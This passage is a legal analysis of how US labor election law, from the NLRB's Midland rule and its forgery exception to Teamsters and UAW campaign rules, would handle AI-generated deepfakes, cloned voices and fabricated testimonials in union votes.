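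A labor reform bill backed by the Carter administration and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, would have abolished the test, but a Senate filibuster blocked the bill in June 1978. Gardner later called on Congress to step in because neither unions nor employers could predict what the Board would do next.

The uncertainty affected cases already under way. In *General Knit*, the regional director rejected the employer's objection under *Shopping Kart*, and the Board then told him to reconsider it under the test it had just revived. The reverse nearly happened in the Eighth Circuit's *NLRB v. Krafcor Corp.* (1983). A regional director had judged a union's letter under the old test, and the Board asked the court to apply *Midland* retroactively. The court found his decision correct under the old test.

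### How the courts received Midland, and the rule today

The appeals courts accepted that the Board had discretion to adopt *Midland*, but some did so reluctantly. Krug and Gammer report that the First Circuit upheld the rule in 1983 without necessarily endorsing it for fundamental, clear-cut misrepresentations. One of its judges, Bailey Aldrich, wrote that the Board seemed to be "burning down the barn to get rid of the rats". In 1984 the Sixth Circuit said it would still set aside an election if a misrepresentation was so pervasive, and the deception so artful, that employees could not separate truth from untruth. The court was writing about leaflets and speeches, but a lawyer challenging an election over a convincing deepfake would want to cite this exception.

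The rule has lasted much longer than any of those before it. In a later case, the employer E.A. Sween called a union flyer misleading and a forgery, and the Seventh Circuit cited *Midland* as the governing law. The Board was still applying the rule in 2014, when it rejected a challenge to the Teamsters' flyer in *Durham School Services*. The NLRB's guide to election misconduct, as posted online in July 2026, reflects the same rule. Its examples don't include ordinary false statements, and none of them mentions AI.

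### When the source is counterfeit

The Board's confidence in voters under *Midland* depends on their knowing who is speaking. In a case involving TEG/LVI Environmental Services, the Board let an election stand even though a union flyer had misrepresented something about the Board. According to the Board's explanation, quoted in a Justice Department brief, the flyer clearly came from the union, so employees "would know that the document emanated from a party" and could discount it as propaganda.

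Suppose an employee instead gets a message in the cloned voice of her union's chief negotiator, telling her to reject the contract he has just negotiated. She sees no reason to discount the message, because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. Experience may even make her easier to fool, since she knows he has read every clause. The members who saw the fabricated SAG-AFTRA video and asked Crabtree-Ireland why he opposed his own deal were reasoning sensibly but were wrong about who had spoken. An invented testimonial from a coworker works in much the same way.

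A careful voter can still be suspicious of a clip that someone forwards to her without a source, but distrusting recordings is riskier than distrusting leaflets. She loses very little by ignoring a leaflet's boast about wages, whereas learning to ignore recordings means she will also ignore a genuine one of her supervisor threatening to close the plant.

The premise that voters can discount propaganda holds up much better when a campaign signs its AI-generated material. If a union puts its name on a false pay table, readers know whose interests the table serves, whether an organizer or a chatbot made up the numbers. Anyone who accepts *Midland* for paper leaflets has little reason to reject it for signed AI-generated material.

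A fake recording is in one respect easier to answer than a false wage claim, because the negotiator it imitates knows what he said and can deny it without collecting payroll records from other companies. But he has to hear about the recording first. The union in *Midland* had three and a half hours' notice of leaflets that the company was handing out at work, whereas a clip in a private group chat might not reach the person it imitates until after the count. If he does deny it in time, voters will have two messages in the same voice and must decide which to believe, unless he can deliver the denial in person or through a channel they already trust.

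Inconsistent rulings are less of a worry for fabrications. Officials will disagree about whether a wage table departs "substantially" from the truth, because that is a matter of degree, but whether a negotiator recorded a particular message usually has a yes-or-no answer. Some cases fall in between, such as a real speech with a sentence cut out, but there are probably fewer of them.

Synthetic media strengthens the argument by *Midland*'s defenders that judging the truth of campaign statements is too burdensome. Krug and Gammer could play down that burden because the parties nearly always conceded that the statement was false and argued only about its importance, timing and likely effect. A party accused of circulating a fake recording may insist that the recording is genuine, or that someone else made it. The regional director would then need forensic evidence, and the experts might disagree.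 Losing parties could also raise a new objection, that any damaging recording was fake. The estimate of 50 complaints a year comes from a time when almost nobody disputed who had written a leaflet, so it could easily be too low.

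## The case for barring forgeries and leaving other falsehoods alone

In *Midland*, the Board decided to let voters judge false claims for themselves. It would intervene over campaign material only if a party's forged documents left voters "unable to recognize propaganda for what it is". This is the *forgery exception*, and the NLRB still lists such forgery first among its examples of conduct that can void an election even without an unfair labor practice.

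Voters can discount a leaflet they know comes from the union, but they have no reason to discount the same words on the company's letterhead. The Board said it would act against such a forgery because of its "deceptive manner", not its substance. On this reasoning, a signed leaflet that overstates the employer's profit tenfold could not void an election, but a forged company memo could, even if every figure in it were right.

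### A forgery that voters could have spotted

The exception applies only when somebody forged a document and the forgery left voters unable to tell that they were reading propaganda. A company that printed telephone directories in Hazleton, Pennsylvania, learned that proving the forgery is not enough.

According to the Third Circuit's *North American Directory Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1991), the plant's 64 production and maintenance employees were due to vote on union representation on 20 July 1989. The company had been mailing them flyers, printed on its own memo paper, that ended "Vote Union No on July 20th". The day before the vote, employees received a memo in a plain envelope, on what looked like the same paper. The memo contrasted an alleged attempt to cut second-shift pay by 25 cents with the vice president's weekly salary, which few workers knew. At the bottom,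 someone had apparently painted over the "No" with correction fluid and drawn a dash, so the company seemed to be asking for a yes vote. The company learned of the memo that afternoon, too late under the 24-hour rule to answer it in a speech on company time. The union won 38 to 26.

The court upheld the result. It treated a false or missing attribution as "necessary but not sufficient", and also considered whether readers could have recognized the memo as fake. The text was in a different typeface, apparently from a home printer, and the "From" line was missing. The judges called it "an amateur production". They also thought employees had no reason to believe that a company which had campaigned hard against the union would suddenly change sides.

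The company had sworn statements from its vice president and nine employees, most of whom said that voters were confused. The Third Circuit held that neither these statements nor proof that the union had made the memo could have changed the result. The test is objective, so the Board looks at the document and decides how a reasonable employee would have understood it.

This makes the outcome depend on the forger's skill. The typeface, the missing line and the correction fluid all helped save the union's win, and anyone with current AI tools could avoid those mistakes in a few minutes. A version of the Hazleton memo without them would have a better chance of voiding an election today, although the judges' point about the company changing sides would still count against the objection.

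The Board once had a broader rule. In *Heintz Division* (1960), one union had hired a racially mixed group of outsiders to stand at the plant gates and hand out literature for its rival, apparently hoping to exploit prejudice. The Board set the election aside and said parties must identify themselves as the sponsors of their propaganda. The Third Circuit limited that decision to its unusual facts, so an unsigned leaflet alone no longer voids an election.

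### A garbled quotation and eighty photographs

The word "forgery" has a narrower meaning than losing parties would like. In *National Labor Relations Board v. E.A. Sween Company* (2011), Judge Lefkow, writing for the Seventh Circuit, considered a flyer that a Teamsters local gave to Chicago-area truck drivers the evening before they voted 27 to 6 for the union. The flyer carried the union's letterhead and logo and opened with an ungrammatical sentence in quotation marks, which began "The U.S. Supreme has held" and said that terms of employment must stay the same during contract negotiations.

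The company argued that the union had forged a Supreme Court ruling. Judge Lefkow took a forgery to mean a counterfeit, and the flyer was not one. No justice would have written the disputed sentence, and the flyer's next sentence explained it with an essentially correct statement of the law. The company's human resources manager testified that at least 19 employees had said within days of the election that they would vote against the union, but the hearing officer gave this hearsay little weight.

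The case was easy because the flyer was clumsy. A union official who asked a chatbot for a supporting quotation might get a fluent one with an invented case name. The result would probably be the same, because drivers would still know the flyer came from the Teamsters. A union that attached a fabricated page from a court opinion would be much closer to forgery.

*Durham School Services* concerned statements attributed to voters. In February 2013, school bus drivers and monitors at three Florida sites voted for the Teamsters by 112 to 74. According to CEI, the union had handed out a flyer the day before with the names and photographs of around 80 eligible voters and captions saying they would vote yes. One of them, April Perez, swore that she had not intended to vote for the union, had not authorized the quotation, and had not wanted to publicize her vote. But she admitted signing, without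 reading it, a waiver that let the union use her photograph.

The Board concluded in 2014 that the company had not shown any misrepresentation, and that the evidence suggested at most "a possible misrepresentation of an employee's sentiments", which *Midland* leaves to the voters. The company later offered an affidavit alleging possible forgery. In *Durham School Services, LP v. NLRB* (2016), the D.C. Circuit left the union's win in place. According to a summary from Midpage, a legal research service, the court agreed that the company's evidence would not justify a hearing even if it were all true.

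One reluctant voter out of about 80, who had signed a waiver, is weak evidence for CEI's claim that the flyer was a plain deception. The Board's second point is more troubling because it would apply even if Perez had signed nothing. The Board treated the union, which had printed the flyer, as its source. But readers would have taken each caption as a colleague's own words, and they would be less inclined to discount a colleague than an organizer.

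### Documents that seem to come from the Board

A separate rule protects the Board's neutrality. Campaigns like to hand out copies of the official sample ballot with their preferred box marked, and some voters may think the government wants them to vote that way. In *Regency Electronics, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), the Seventh Circuit described an election that the Board threw out solely because a company had given employees an altered copy of the ballot the day before.

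In *SDC Investment* (1985), the Board set out a two-step test for altered ballots. It first checks whether the ballot clearly shows on its face who prepared it. If the source is unclear, the Board examines the contents and how the document reached voters to decide whether it tended to make voters think the Board favored one side. The union in that case had added a handwritten Spanish translation to the ballot and, in the same lettering, a reminder to vote yes. Spanish-speaking employees might have thought the Board had written both, so the Board ordered a new election.

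Small details decided these cases. In *Service Corporation International v. National Labor Relations Board* (2007), the D.C. Circuit upheld a union's 23 to 20 win at a funeral home in San Jose, California, although the union had mailed out a copy of the ballot with the Board's seal, an X in the union's box and no indication of who had marked it. The copy was off-center, had stray photocopier marks and came in a union envelope with an organizer's business card. Employees had also received 20 to 30 other mailings from the union, and the company had posted the Board's official notice saying that the Board does not endorse any choice. In *Sofitel* (2004), by contrast, the Board had ordered a new election where the marked ballot was the only propaganda the union sent and there was no evidence that employees had seen the disclaimer.

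Two months after the San Jose ruling, the Board found a simpler solution that avoided much of the argument about envelopes and stray marks. In *Ryder Memorial Hospital*, according to FordHarrison's *Distribution of Altered Sample Ballot Not Objectionable* (2007), it printed the disclaimer on the ballot itself. A party may now circulate a marked copy without putting the election at risk, as long as it is an actual reproduction of the revised ballot, including the disclaimer.

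A party can also claim the Board's support in its own name. In the NLRB's *TEG/LVI Environmental Services* (1998), a union told a mostly immigrant workforce, in a Spanish flyer, that the Board "wants the workers" to have a union. The union won 97 to 87, and its win stood because the flyer clearly came from the union. The Department of Justice's *TEG/LVI Environmental Servs., Inc. v. NLRB* (2000) lists what the hearing officer looked for, including official letterhead, a seal and the Board's typeface. He also noticed that the flyer's Spanish name for the Board was not the one the Board uses.

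### The Sixth Circuit's wider exception

The Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, goes further than the Board. The exception it made in *Van Dorn* (1984) for pervasive and artful deception can apply even if nobody can prove a forgery.

The Sixth Circuit applied this approach in *Dayton Hudson Department Store Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1993). Employees of a department store in Westland, Michigan, had voted 274 to 179 for the United Auto Workers. Three days before the vote, the union mailed them a letter that began "Dear Fellow Hudson's Employee" and ended with the name of the employees' organizing committee. A paid union representative had written it. The letter said that the store had claimed a profit of more than $60 million the year before. The store's total sales that year were actually $52.5 million, and its profit was $1.4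 million.

The Board thought employees would recognize the letter as campaign material. The court told the Board to reconsider because it had not examined whether the letter was artful enough to meet the *Van Dorn* standard. Judge Keith dissented, pointing out that the *Van Dorn* passage was a remark that had not decided that case. He would have required proof of forgery.

The company also said it had learned, a year after the vote, that the union had used forged authorization cards, which employees sign to show their support. The Board had refused to investigate because nobody claimed that voters had seen the cards. The court ordered a hearing, reasoning that hidden forgeries could be worse than visible ones because employees had no chance to examine them.

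That hearing went badly for the company. The NLRB's *Dayton Hudson Corp* (1994) adopted the findings of an administrative law judge, Marion Ladwig, who called the main witness's story of forging cards a "total fabrication". The witness was a former leader of the organizing campaign who had turned against the union. Someone other than the employee had signed four of the 268 cards that the union submitted, three of them with the absent employee's permission. The union had not known about this, and the four cards had not affected the vote. The letter was also ruled permissible, because it had arrived in a union envelope, the organizing committee had at least tacitly approved it, and employees had no reason to think that the committee knew more about profits than the union.

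By then the Sixth Circuit had begun to develop a list of factors, which it applied in *National Labor Relations Board v. United Steel Service, Inc* (2005). It considered the falsehood's timing, nature and extent, the employer's chance to respond, whether voters knew the source, and any evidence that the falsehood affected them. Organizers at the company had wrongly told workers that the law required bargaining to start from their current wages and benefits. Five employees gave statements, but only one said when he had heard the claim, and the company did not show that it had lacked time to reply. Everyone knew the union was the source. Seven of the union's 46 voters would have had to switch to change the result. The court upheld the result without a hearing.

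The Uniserv factors overlap heavily with the old *Hollywood Ceramics* test, so *Van Dorn* brings back some of the uncertainty that *Midland* was meant to end. Neither company got a new election under the exception, which suggests that it is narrow in practice. Its status elsewhere is unsettled. The Seventh Circuit saw no need to decide in *E.A. Sween* whether to adopt it, and the D.C. Circuit said in the TEG/LVI case that the company would lose with or without it. Board Member Oviatt wrote in 1991 that an extreme enough deception might require an inquiry even without evidence of forgery.

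### A cloned organizer

The 60 warehouse workers from the earlier example vote at 8 a.m. on a Thursday. The night before, they get a voice message that seems to come from the organizer they have been meeting every week. The speaker says that the union plans to call a strike within a month and apologizes for not telling them sooner. The voice is a clone, and the union loses 31 to 29.

If the union can trace the message to the company, it will probably get a new election, because the message is forged and workers who recognize the organizer's voice have no reason to suspect that it comes from the other side. The company's lawyer could argue that a recording is not a "document", since all the forgeries in these decisions were on paper and the NLRB's guide mentions only documents. The Board would probably reject that argument, because a familiar voice identifies a speaker at least as well as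 a letterhead does. In the Sixth Circuit, the union could also rely on *Van Dorn*, which does not require a document.

The union's position is much weaker if it cannot find out who made the message. *Midland* refers to forged documents that "a party has used". That would cover a company that knowingly passed on an outsider's fake, but the test for a message from an anonymous account can be very hard to meet. In a case about racial appeals, summarized in a digest of 2012 decisions from the NLRB (2013), a court would have acted on an outsider's remarks only if they made a rational and uncoerced choice impossible. Venable's *NLRB Election Upheld* (1999) reports that the Fourth Circuit let a union's win stand although a racially inflammatory rumor had spread through the plant the day before. An anonymous clone is more persuasive than a rumor, but the Board might well treat it the same way.

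Suppose instead that the clone tells workers to vote no. Following the Hazleton case, a regional director could decide that nobody would believe an organizer had turned against her own union overnight. The confusion among SAG-AFTRA members over their own negotiator's position is evidence against that assumption. The present rule could therefore protect workers from the plausible lie about a strike but not from this more brazen fake.

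### A manager threatening to close the plant

A fabricated video shows the warehouse manager telling supervisors that head office will close the site if the union wins. *Midland* did not change the rules on threats, so a real threat of this kind can still void an election. The fake might frighten some workers into voting no and anger others into voting yes, so either side could complain about it.

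The losing side must prove that the election "was not fairly conducted", under the Sixth Circuit's standard in *Dayton Hudson* for a party attacking an election. If the union loses, it will offer the video as evidence of a threat and must show that the manager really made it. If the company loses, it will call the video a forgery and must show that he didn't. If nobody can establish whether the video is real, it may not help either side overturn the result.

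A sworn denial from the manager might get the company a hearing, though *Durham* shows that a late suggestion of forgery is not enough. The company would then want the original file and the account records, which the forger has good reason to hide. The court in *Dayton Hudson* was sympathetic to this problem, finding it "hardly surprising" that the company lacked details about cards the union held. But if the forger is anonymous, the AI service he used may be the only party with any records.

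A manager who did make the threat can also claim that a genuine video of it is fake. The benefit of dismissing a genuine recording this way is called the *liar's dividend*, and the burden of proof makes it larger when the union has lost. If an outsider forged the video, the workers may have voted in fear of a closure that nobody had threatened, and neither the rule on threats nor the forgery exception clearly helps them.

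### Testimonials under real names

The union emails a video in which twelve named warehouse workers explain why they are voting yes. The faces and voices match the workers' own, but an AI tool generated the clips, and three of the workers never agreed to take part.

The election would probably stand. The video carries the union's name, and *Durham* suggests that a false account of a coworker's voting intentions is an ordinary misrepresentation. *Van Dorn* would add little to the case for overturning the election, because voters know who sent the video. But a moving, speaking likeness is much closer to a forged statement than a caption under a photograph is. The three workers could fairly say that the union had faked statements from them, and no decision discussed here settles whether that counts as forgery when the publisher is known.

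Consent is also unclear. A waiver like the one Perez signed lets a union use a photograph, but it probably does not permit the union to invent a speech for the person pictured. NLRB guidance lets employers ask for volunteers for a campaign video if, among other conditions, they announce its purpose and promise that nobody will be penalized for refusing. The guidance does not cover a company that generates its employees' testimonials without asking them.

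The result could change if the clips carried no union name and seemed to come straight from the workers. Judge Ladwig accepted the letter in *Dayton Hudson* partly because no committee member had disowned it. Here the three people shown would deny making the clips, and a short affidavit from each would be enough to prove the forgery.

### A counterfeit Board notice

Anyone can now generate a notice with the Board's seal, typeface and correct Spanish name. If a party circulated one that recommended a yes vote, the Board would almost certainly order a new election. It could apply either the forgery exception or the rule on altered documents. *Ryder Memorial* would be no defense, since that decision protects only true copies of the ballot with the disclaimer. The party's best argument would be that the genuine notice, which says the Board takes no side, was on the wall.

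Forgery is easy to prove because the regional office knows what it has issued. Not knowing who the forger is may also matter less here. The Justice Department's brief describes *Columbia Tanning* (1978), in which the Board set aside an election after a state labor commissioner, who was not a party, endorsed the union on official stationery the day before the vote. Immigrant employees could easily have confused him with the Board. If the Board would act on a real official's letter, it has at least as much reason to act on a letter forged in its own name.

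The rule fits less well if the notice says that voting has moved to Friday. Such a notice does not suggest that the Board favors anyone, so the wording of the rule on altered documents does not cover it. It is certainly a forgery, but it contains no propaganda for voters to recognize. If people had missed the vote, the Board would probably find a way to order a rerun, perhaps by going back to the general idea of laboratory conditions. Still, it would be awkward for the exception's wording to miss one of the most harmful forgeries.

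### A labeled parody

Finally, the union posts an AI-generated video of the manager singing about how little he pays. The video displays the words "AI parody" and the union's logo throughout. The election stands because the forgery exception does not cover fakes that voters can recognize as propaganda. The employer may find the video insulting, but insults were acceptable even under *Hollywood Ceramics*.

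A weaker label makes this harder. According to Crabtree-Ireland, many members missed the fine-print label in the fake video's caption. A judge applying the objective test would have to decide whether a reasonable employee reads captions. Someone may also download the clip and forward it without the caption, and the law does not specify which version counts. In the San Jose case, the union's envelope showed employees where an unmarked ballot had come from. A caption does the same for a video, but it is much easier to remove. A union that put its label only in the caption would bear some responsibility if the clip spread without it, whereas one that put the label across the picture could reasonably blame whoever cropped it out.

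### The objection that the line is arbitrary

Workers who believe a lie are equally misinformed whether it is signed or forged. In *Midland* the company reproduced part of a genuine union report and left out the instructions needed to understand it. A forged report could hardly have done more damage, but only a forgery could have led to a new election. Member Hurtgen made a similar complaint in his dissent from the NLRB's TEG/LVI decision. His colleagues had relied on voters knowing that the union sent the flyer, but he wrote that "the vice lies in the message itself". Employees who thought the Board wanted a union had been misled about the agency running their election, no matter who told them.

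Defenders of the exception can answer that origin is easier to prove than truth. In *General Knit*, the Board had to work out which company the leaflet's profit claim referred to and how much the claim mattered to voters. With a suspected forgery, it can start by asking the supposed author whether he wrote it. Officials are less likely to disagree about his answer than about whether a pay table departs "substantially" from the facts, so campaigners can predict what will get them into trouble.

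The hearing on the forgery claim about the *Dayton Hudson* cards lasted only four days, although the Board did not reject the claim until August 1994, more than four years after the vote. Most of the delay came from arguments about whether to hold a hearing and from the company's refusal to bargain in the meantime. The case is better evidence that a false claim of forgery can cause long delays than that forgery is hard to establish.

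Origin is easy to prove only if the Board asks whether the people named on a message stand behind it, rather than who drafted it. Judge Ladwig warned against investigating who had drafted a letter that its signatories accepted, and compared the letter to one that a lawyer writes for a company president to sign. The same reasoning covers a leaflet that a chatbot drafts and the organizing committee named on it approves.

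The better reason for treating forgeries differently is that voters cannot guard against a speaker they have mistaken for somebody else. But that doesn't justify limiting the rule to documents or to material that hides its publisher. A video that a union publishes under its own name, showing a coworker saying words she never said, also deceives voters about who is speaking. An organization writing its own rule could bar any material that falsely presents a real person or office as its author or speaker, whatever the medium and whoever publishes it, with an exception for parody labeled on the picture or in the sound itself.

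## The case for policing conduct and access instead of content

In the United States, federal law regulates how people campaign in union officer elections. Nobody may threaten a member for taking sides or spend the union's money on a candidate, and the union must give every candidate the same chance to reach the voters. The law does not regulate the contents of campaign literature and has no counterpart to the Board's forgery exception.

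The main reason not to police content, as in ratification votes, is that the officials in charge are often campaigning themselves. A president running for reelection controls the staff, the newspaper and the mailing list. If he could also refuse to mail a challenger's leaflet by calling it false, he could suppress true accusations too. There is also a reason to treat threats and misuse of money more severely than lies. A candidate can, at least in principle, answer a lie, but a member who fears for her job will keep quiet, and a challenger who buys his own stamps can't match a magazine that the union pays for.

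### What the 1959 Act requires

Congress passed the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act in 1959, after Senate hearings exposed embezzlement and rigged elections in several unions. The Act gives members a right to express their views, including on candidates, subject to reasonable union rules. Courts have read this right broadly. In *Salzhandler v. Caputo* (1963), the financial secretary of a painters' local had accused its president, in a leaflet, of mishandling money. A union trial board found the leaflet libelous, removed him from office and barred him from the union's affairs for five years. A federal appeals court held that the union could not punish him for the leaflet even if it was libelous. The president could still sue for libel in court, where union officials would not decide the case.

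The Act also requires a union to send any candidate's literature to the members on reasonable request, at the candidate's expense, and to treat all candidates alike. A Labor Department rule, 29 CFR 452.70, bars the union from demanding to read the literature first or cutting anything from it, including insults aimed at other candidates. The rule also bars the union from refusing to send the literature because it fears a libel suit.

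Section 401(g) of the Act bars anyone from using union or employer funds to promote a candidate. UAW Local 412 (2026), an auto workers' local in Michigan, reminded its members of this rule before they elected convention delegates that April. A company that paid for a fake video to help its favorite candidate would therefore break the law, and nobody would have to prove that the video was fake.

A broader clause requires "adequate safeguards" for a fair election, such as letting candidates send observers to the polls and the count. The Labor Department treats it as a general rule of fairness. The clause binds the union, not the forger, but if union officers knew that a forged notice gave the wrong ballot deadline and said nothing, a losing candidate could argue that they had failed to provide adequate safeguards.

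Under the outcome test, a court orders a new election only if a violation of these rules may have affected the result. The Supreme Court made this test easier to satisfy in a 1968 case about a hotel workers' local in New York. It held that a proven violation creates a presumption that the result may have been affected, which the union must then rebut. This presumption helps a candidate whose opponent used the union's printing press, but not one whose opponent lied, because lying doesn't violate the rules.

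The Act's election rules cover votes for officers and the delegates who choose them, but not votes on contracts, so they would not have applied to the vote in which the SAG-AFTRA deepfake appeared.

### Equal means of reply in the Teamsters' rules

The Teamsters elect their national leaders under more detailed rules, which an outside election supervisor enforces. Many of these rules go beyond federal election law, according to TDU's *FAQs*, but they do not cover elections for local union officers. The Office of the Election Supervisor for the International Brotherhood of Teamsters publishes the most relevant article, *Campaigning and Access*.

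Candidates can have the union send their literature by post or email. They give it directly to a mailing service, so union officials don't see it beforehand. Candidates for national office also get free space in the union's magazine and on its website, and the union pays for one mailing of everyone's material before the ballots go out. Members may campaign in the lots where other Teamsters park for work. The supervisor must also hold and record at least one forum for the candidates for general president.

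The rules are much stricter about anything the union pays for. Its magazine may not support or attack a candidate, print an unflattering picture of one, or use a "larger or more attractive picture" of one than before without a good journalistic reason. An editor who used AI to make the president look ten years younger could break this rule, but the rule would not stop a challenger from putting an entirely invented photograph in his own mailing.

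Neither the article nor the summary of changes in the Teamsters' *Rules for 2025-2026 IBT Election* has a provision on AI. The union did update the rules to make campaigns declare what they spend on digital advertising and social media. That could expose the backer of an expensive advertising campaign, but a forger who clones a voice with a free tool and posts the audio in a group chat has no spending to declare.

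The union may not refuse to distribute a candidate's literature because of its contents, so if a candidate asks it to email members a link to a fabricated recording of her rival, the union has to send it. The email must include a notice that it is campaign literature and that the union does not endorse it. The notice helps members see that somebody is trying to win their vote, but they can't tell from it that the voice in the recording is a clone. They may reasonably assume that a rival's embarrassing remarks are genuine even when his opponent is circulating them.

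### The postcard that linked to a victory announcement

The Local 63 postcard with the outdated "WE WON!" page is the closest the Teamsters' supervisor has recently come to ruling on a message that could keep people from voting. Rosemary Stedronsky filed the protest for Power for All, a rival slate (a group of candidates who run together).

The Office of the Election Supervisor traced the oversight to Randy Cammack, the local's secretary-treasurer. The national campaign had told him to update the page before the postcards went out, but he hadn't. He said that because of his age he was not very familiar with technology. The page also showed the date of the earlier election, 20 October 2025, and the postcard said that ballots would "arrive soon". A member who read both carefully would have realized that the victory was an old one.

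That was enough to reject the protest, but the supervisor, a retired judge named Timothy Hillman, also wrote that a misleading page would not by itself break the rules, because they "neither prohibit nor regulate the content of campaign literature". The wording comes from a 1991 decision, and an earlier supervisor rejected a complaint about misleading campaigning on similar grounds in 1996. A slate that deliberately did what Cammack did by accident could therefore cite the same decisions. It might still lose, because Hillman also found that nobody had tried to suppress turnout, and he could perhaps have treated a deliberate attempt as interference with the vote.

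Hillman also applied the outcome test. Members cast 1,302 ballots, 67 of which were challenged and never counted. The lowest-placed winner had 872 votes and the highest-placed loser had 258, a gap of 614. Even if all 67 challenged ballots had gone to that loser, the gap would have been 547. Hillman wrote that Stedronsky had not shown that anyone was misled, let alone more than 547 people.

The number of people a deception must reach to change a result depends on what it makes them do. If the page kept members from voting, 548 supporters of the losing candidate would have had to stay away to change just one of the local's 20 delegate seats. That is equal to 42% of the number who voted. More realistically, some of the members who stayed away would have favored the winners. If a quarter of them did, nearly 1,100 members would have had to stay away. If they would have split the way the actual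 voters did, the result would have been the same however many stayed away.

A message that makes people switch sides needs to change only about half as many votes as the margin, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Here 274 switched votes would have reversed the result for that one seat. Hillman seems to have overlooked this elsewhere in the same decision. Stedronsky had also complained that the union's general president, Sean O'Brien, campaigned for the winning slate in a speech at a local meeting. Hillman found that O'Brien had not, and added that the speech could not have affected the outcome because 349 members attended and the margin was 547. But 349 is more than the 274 needed. It is very unlikely that a fifteen-minute speech converted most of the room. However, a recording that appeared to show a candidate taking a bribe might convert that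 many people, and comparing the size of the audience with the margin would then wrongly rule out an effect on the result.

The local took the page down as soon as it heard of the protest, but the formal decision came much later. Judging by the case number, Stedronsky filed the protest on 3 March, more than three weeks before the count. Hillman ruled on 27 May, two months after the count.

### A marked sample ballot at Caesars Palace

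In June 2026, the Teamsters' delegates met in Las Vegas to nominate candidates for national office. A candidate needed at least 5% of the delegates' ballots to go before the full membership. On the morning of the vote, about six supporters of O'Brien's slate stood by the escalators to the voting room and handed out a marked sample ballot. The opposing Fearless Slate filed a protest that night, according to the Office of the Election Supervisor for the International Brotherhood of Teamsters in *Battiste & Fearless Slate, 2026 ESD 123* (2026).

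Marianna Battiste, a Fearless candidate, argued that delegates could mistake the handout for official instructions. The handout listed the offices in ballot style, with the time and place of the vote, but named only O'Brien's candidates and told readers to "ignore the names of opposing Candidates". The decision quotes it as giving the date as Tuesday 15 June, although that Tuesday was the 16th, but the mistake can hardly have mattered to people already on their way to vote.

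Hillman rejected the protest. Each page had "SAMPLE BALLOT" across it in a large blue watermark, and supervisors had for decades allowed sample ballots that were clearly campaign material. Delegates voted electronically, so nobody could have mistaken the sheet for the real ballot, and no delegate reported being confused. The escalators were also outside the areas where the convention rules banned campaigning. In 2011 a supervisor had found a violation when supporters of James Hoffa's slate handed out sample ballots on the convention floor, but because the floor was off limits to campaigners.

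The supervisor's office had also seen the handout in advance. According to the slate's lawyer, the campaign asked for approval the evening before and received it after agreeing to remove its colorful advertising and slogan from the back of each page. A senior official in the supervisor's office confirmed the conversation. Asking first was sensible, because the campaign could learn whether its plan was acceptable before acting on it. But removing the slogan also removed the clearest sign of who had made the sheet. In NLRB elections, the Board would first ask whether a marked ballot identified its source. Hillman also had to judge a document his own office had helped to shape, which is awkward for a neutral official, even though Battiste could appeal to somebody else.

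His reasoning on the outcome is less convincing than his reasoning on the watermark. He relied heavily on turnout, since 1,568 of the 1,570 eligible delegates voted. This is excellent evidence that the handout and the crowd kept almost nobody from voting, but very little evidence about whether anyone voted differently. Far fewer votes could also have mattered here than in Local 63, because 5% of 1,568 is only 79 votes, and a candidate just below that threshold would have needed a handful more. There was no evidence, however, that any candidate had lost even a handful of votes because of the handout. No Fearless candidate reached 5%, so O'Brien's whole slate won office without a vote of the membership.

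The right of reply can achieve little on the day itself when most delegates vote early. Voting opened at 7 a.m., and 1,253 delegates, 80% of the total, had voted by 9 a.m. If someone had sent delegates at 6:30 that morning a cloned recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race, a denial two hours later would have reached most of them after they had voted.

### The image of a bound and gagged candidate

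The rules on conduct worked well in one case during the United Auto Workers' 2026 election. On 16 July, Ray Jensen, an organizer on the union's national staff, commented on a Facebook post by Will Lehman, who was running for president against the incumbent, Shawn Fain. The comment was an image of Lehman bound and gagged, bleeding from the mouth, with an armed figure aiming a rifle at him from behind. Payday Report's *Fain Aide Removed Over Death Threat Against UAW Prez Candidate* and the World Socialist Web Site's *Workers welcome 2-year suspension of UAW International organizer for death threat* (2026) both describe the image as AI-generated. The second article, whose publisher supported Lehman, also reports that Jensen admitted the account and the post were his.

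A court-appointed monitor, Neil Barofsky, supervised the election. He found that the post broke Rule 4-4, which prohibits threats, intimidation, retaliation and "improper interference or reprisal of any kind". The finding did not depend on AI, which his account in the UAW Monitor's *UAW International Officer Elections* does not mention. In a settlement on 4 August, Jensen accepted a two-year suspension from the union and a permanent ban on running for elected office in it. He also had to apologize to Lehman and stay out of every campaign for the rest of the election.

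The monitor resolved the case in 19 days, about two and a half weeks before the first ballots went out. He didn't have to decide whether anyone would mistake the picture for a photograph, since a drawing would have been just as much of a threat. He also didn't have to decide how many people had seen it or whether it would change any votes. The Teamsters' rules similarly exempt timely complaints about threats and violence from the outcome test, which makes sense because a threat harms its target even if he wins the election.

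Lehman also had a chance to reply, and he confronted Fain about the image at the presidential forum that the monitor held on 30 July. Payday Report writes that Fain refused to condemn it, while the World Socialist Web Site quotes him as saying, "I don't condone that stuff". Members could watch the exchange for themselves.

The penalty did not necessarily stop Jensen's pay from the union, which had been $202,000 the year before. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Official who threatened rank-and-file candidate Will Lehman suspended from UAW membership* (2026), the monitor's office told Lehman's lawyers that the union would decide whether to keep paying him. The lawyers objected, and the office said it would look into the matter.

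Barofsky used the same rule again on 1 September, while members were voting. He found that Dave Green, a regional director running for reelection, had pressured union staff not to support his opponent, partly by threatening consequences, and ordered him to stop. The case involved no forged or misleading material. Conduct rules exist to prevent this kind of abuse by a boss, and an organization that looked only for deepfakes would miss it.

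### A convincing fake that threatens nobody

Suppose Jensen had instead made a calm, realistic video in which Lehman announced that he was withdrawing and asked his supporters to vote for Fain. It would probably have damaged Lehman's campaign more than the picture of the rifle did, but it would have been much harder to punish. It would have contained no threat. If Jensen had made it at home in the evening with a free tool, he would have used no union money, equipment or working time. Lehman would still have had the same access to members as every other candidate.

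His lawyers could argue that a forged withdrawal is "improper interference" under Rule 4-4. That reading is reasonable, and a monitor who wanted to act would probably adopt it. But the phrase appears in a list of threats and reprisals, and Barofsky's published findings under the rule concern threats and pressure. A fake that made Lehman seem to insult retirees would be even harder to fit under the rule, because it looks more like ordinary negative campaigning.

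AI also weakens the rules on resources, because a cheap fake leaves no invoices or staff absences for an investigator to find. Those rules still apply when a union press officer makes a deepfake on her office computer, or when a campaign sends one through the union's newsletter.

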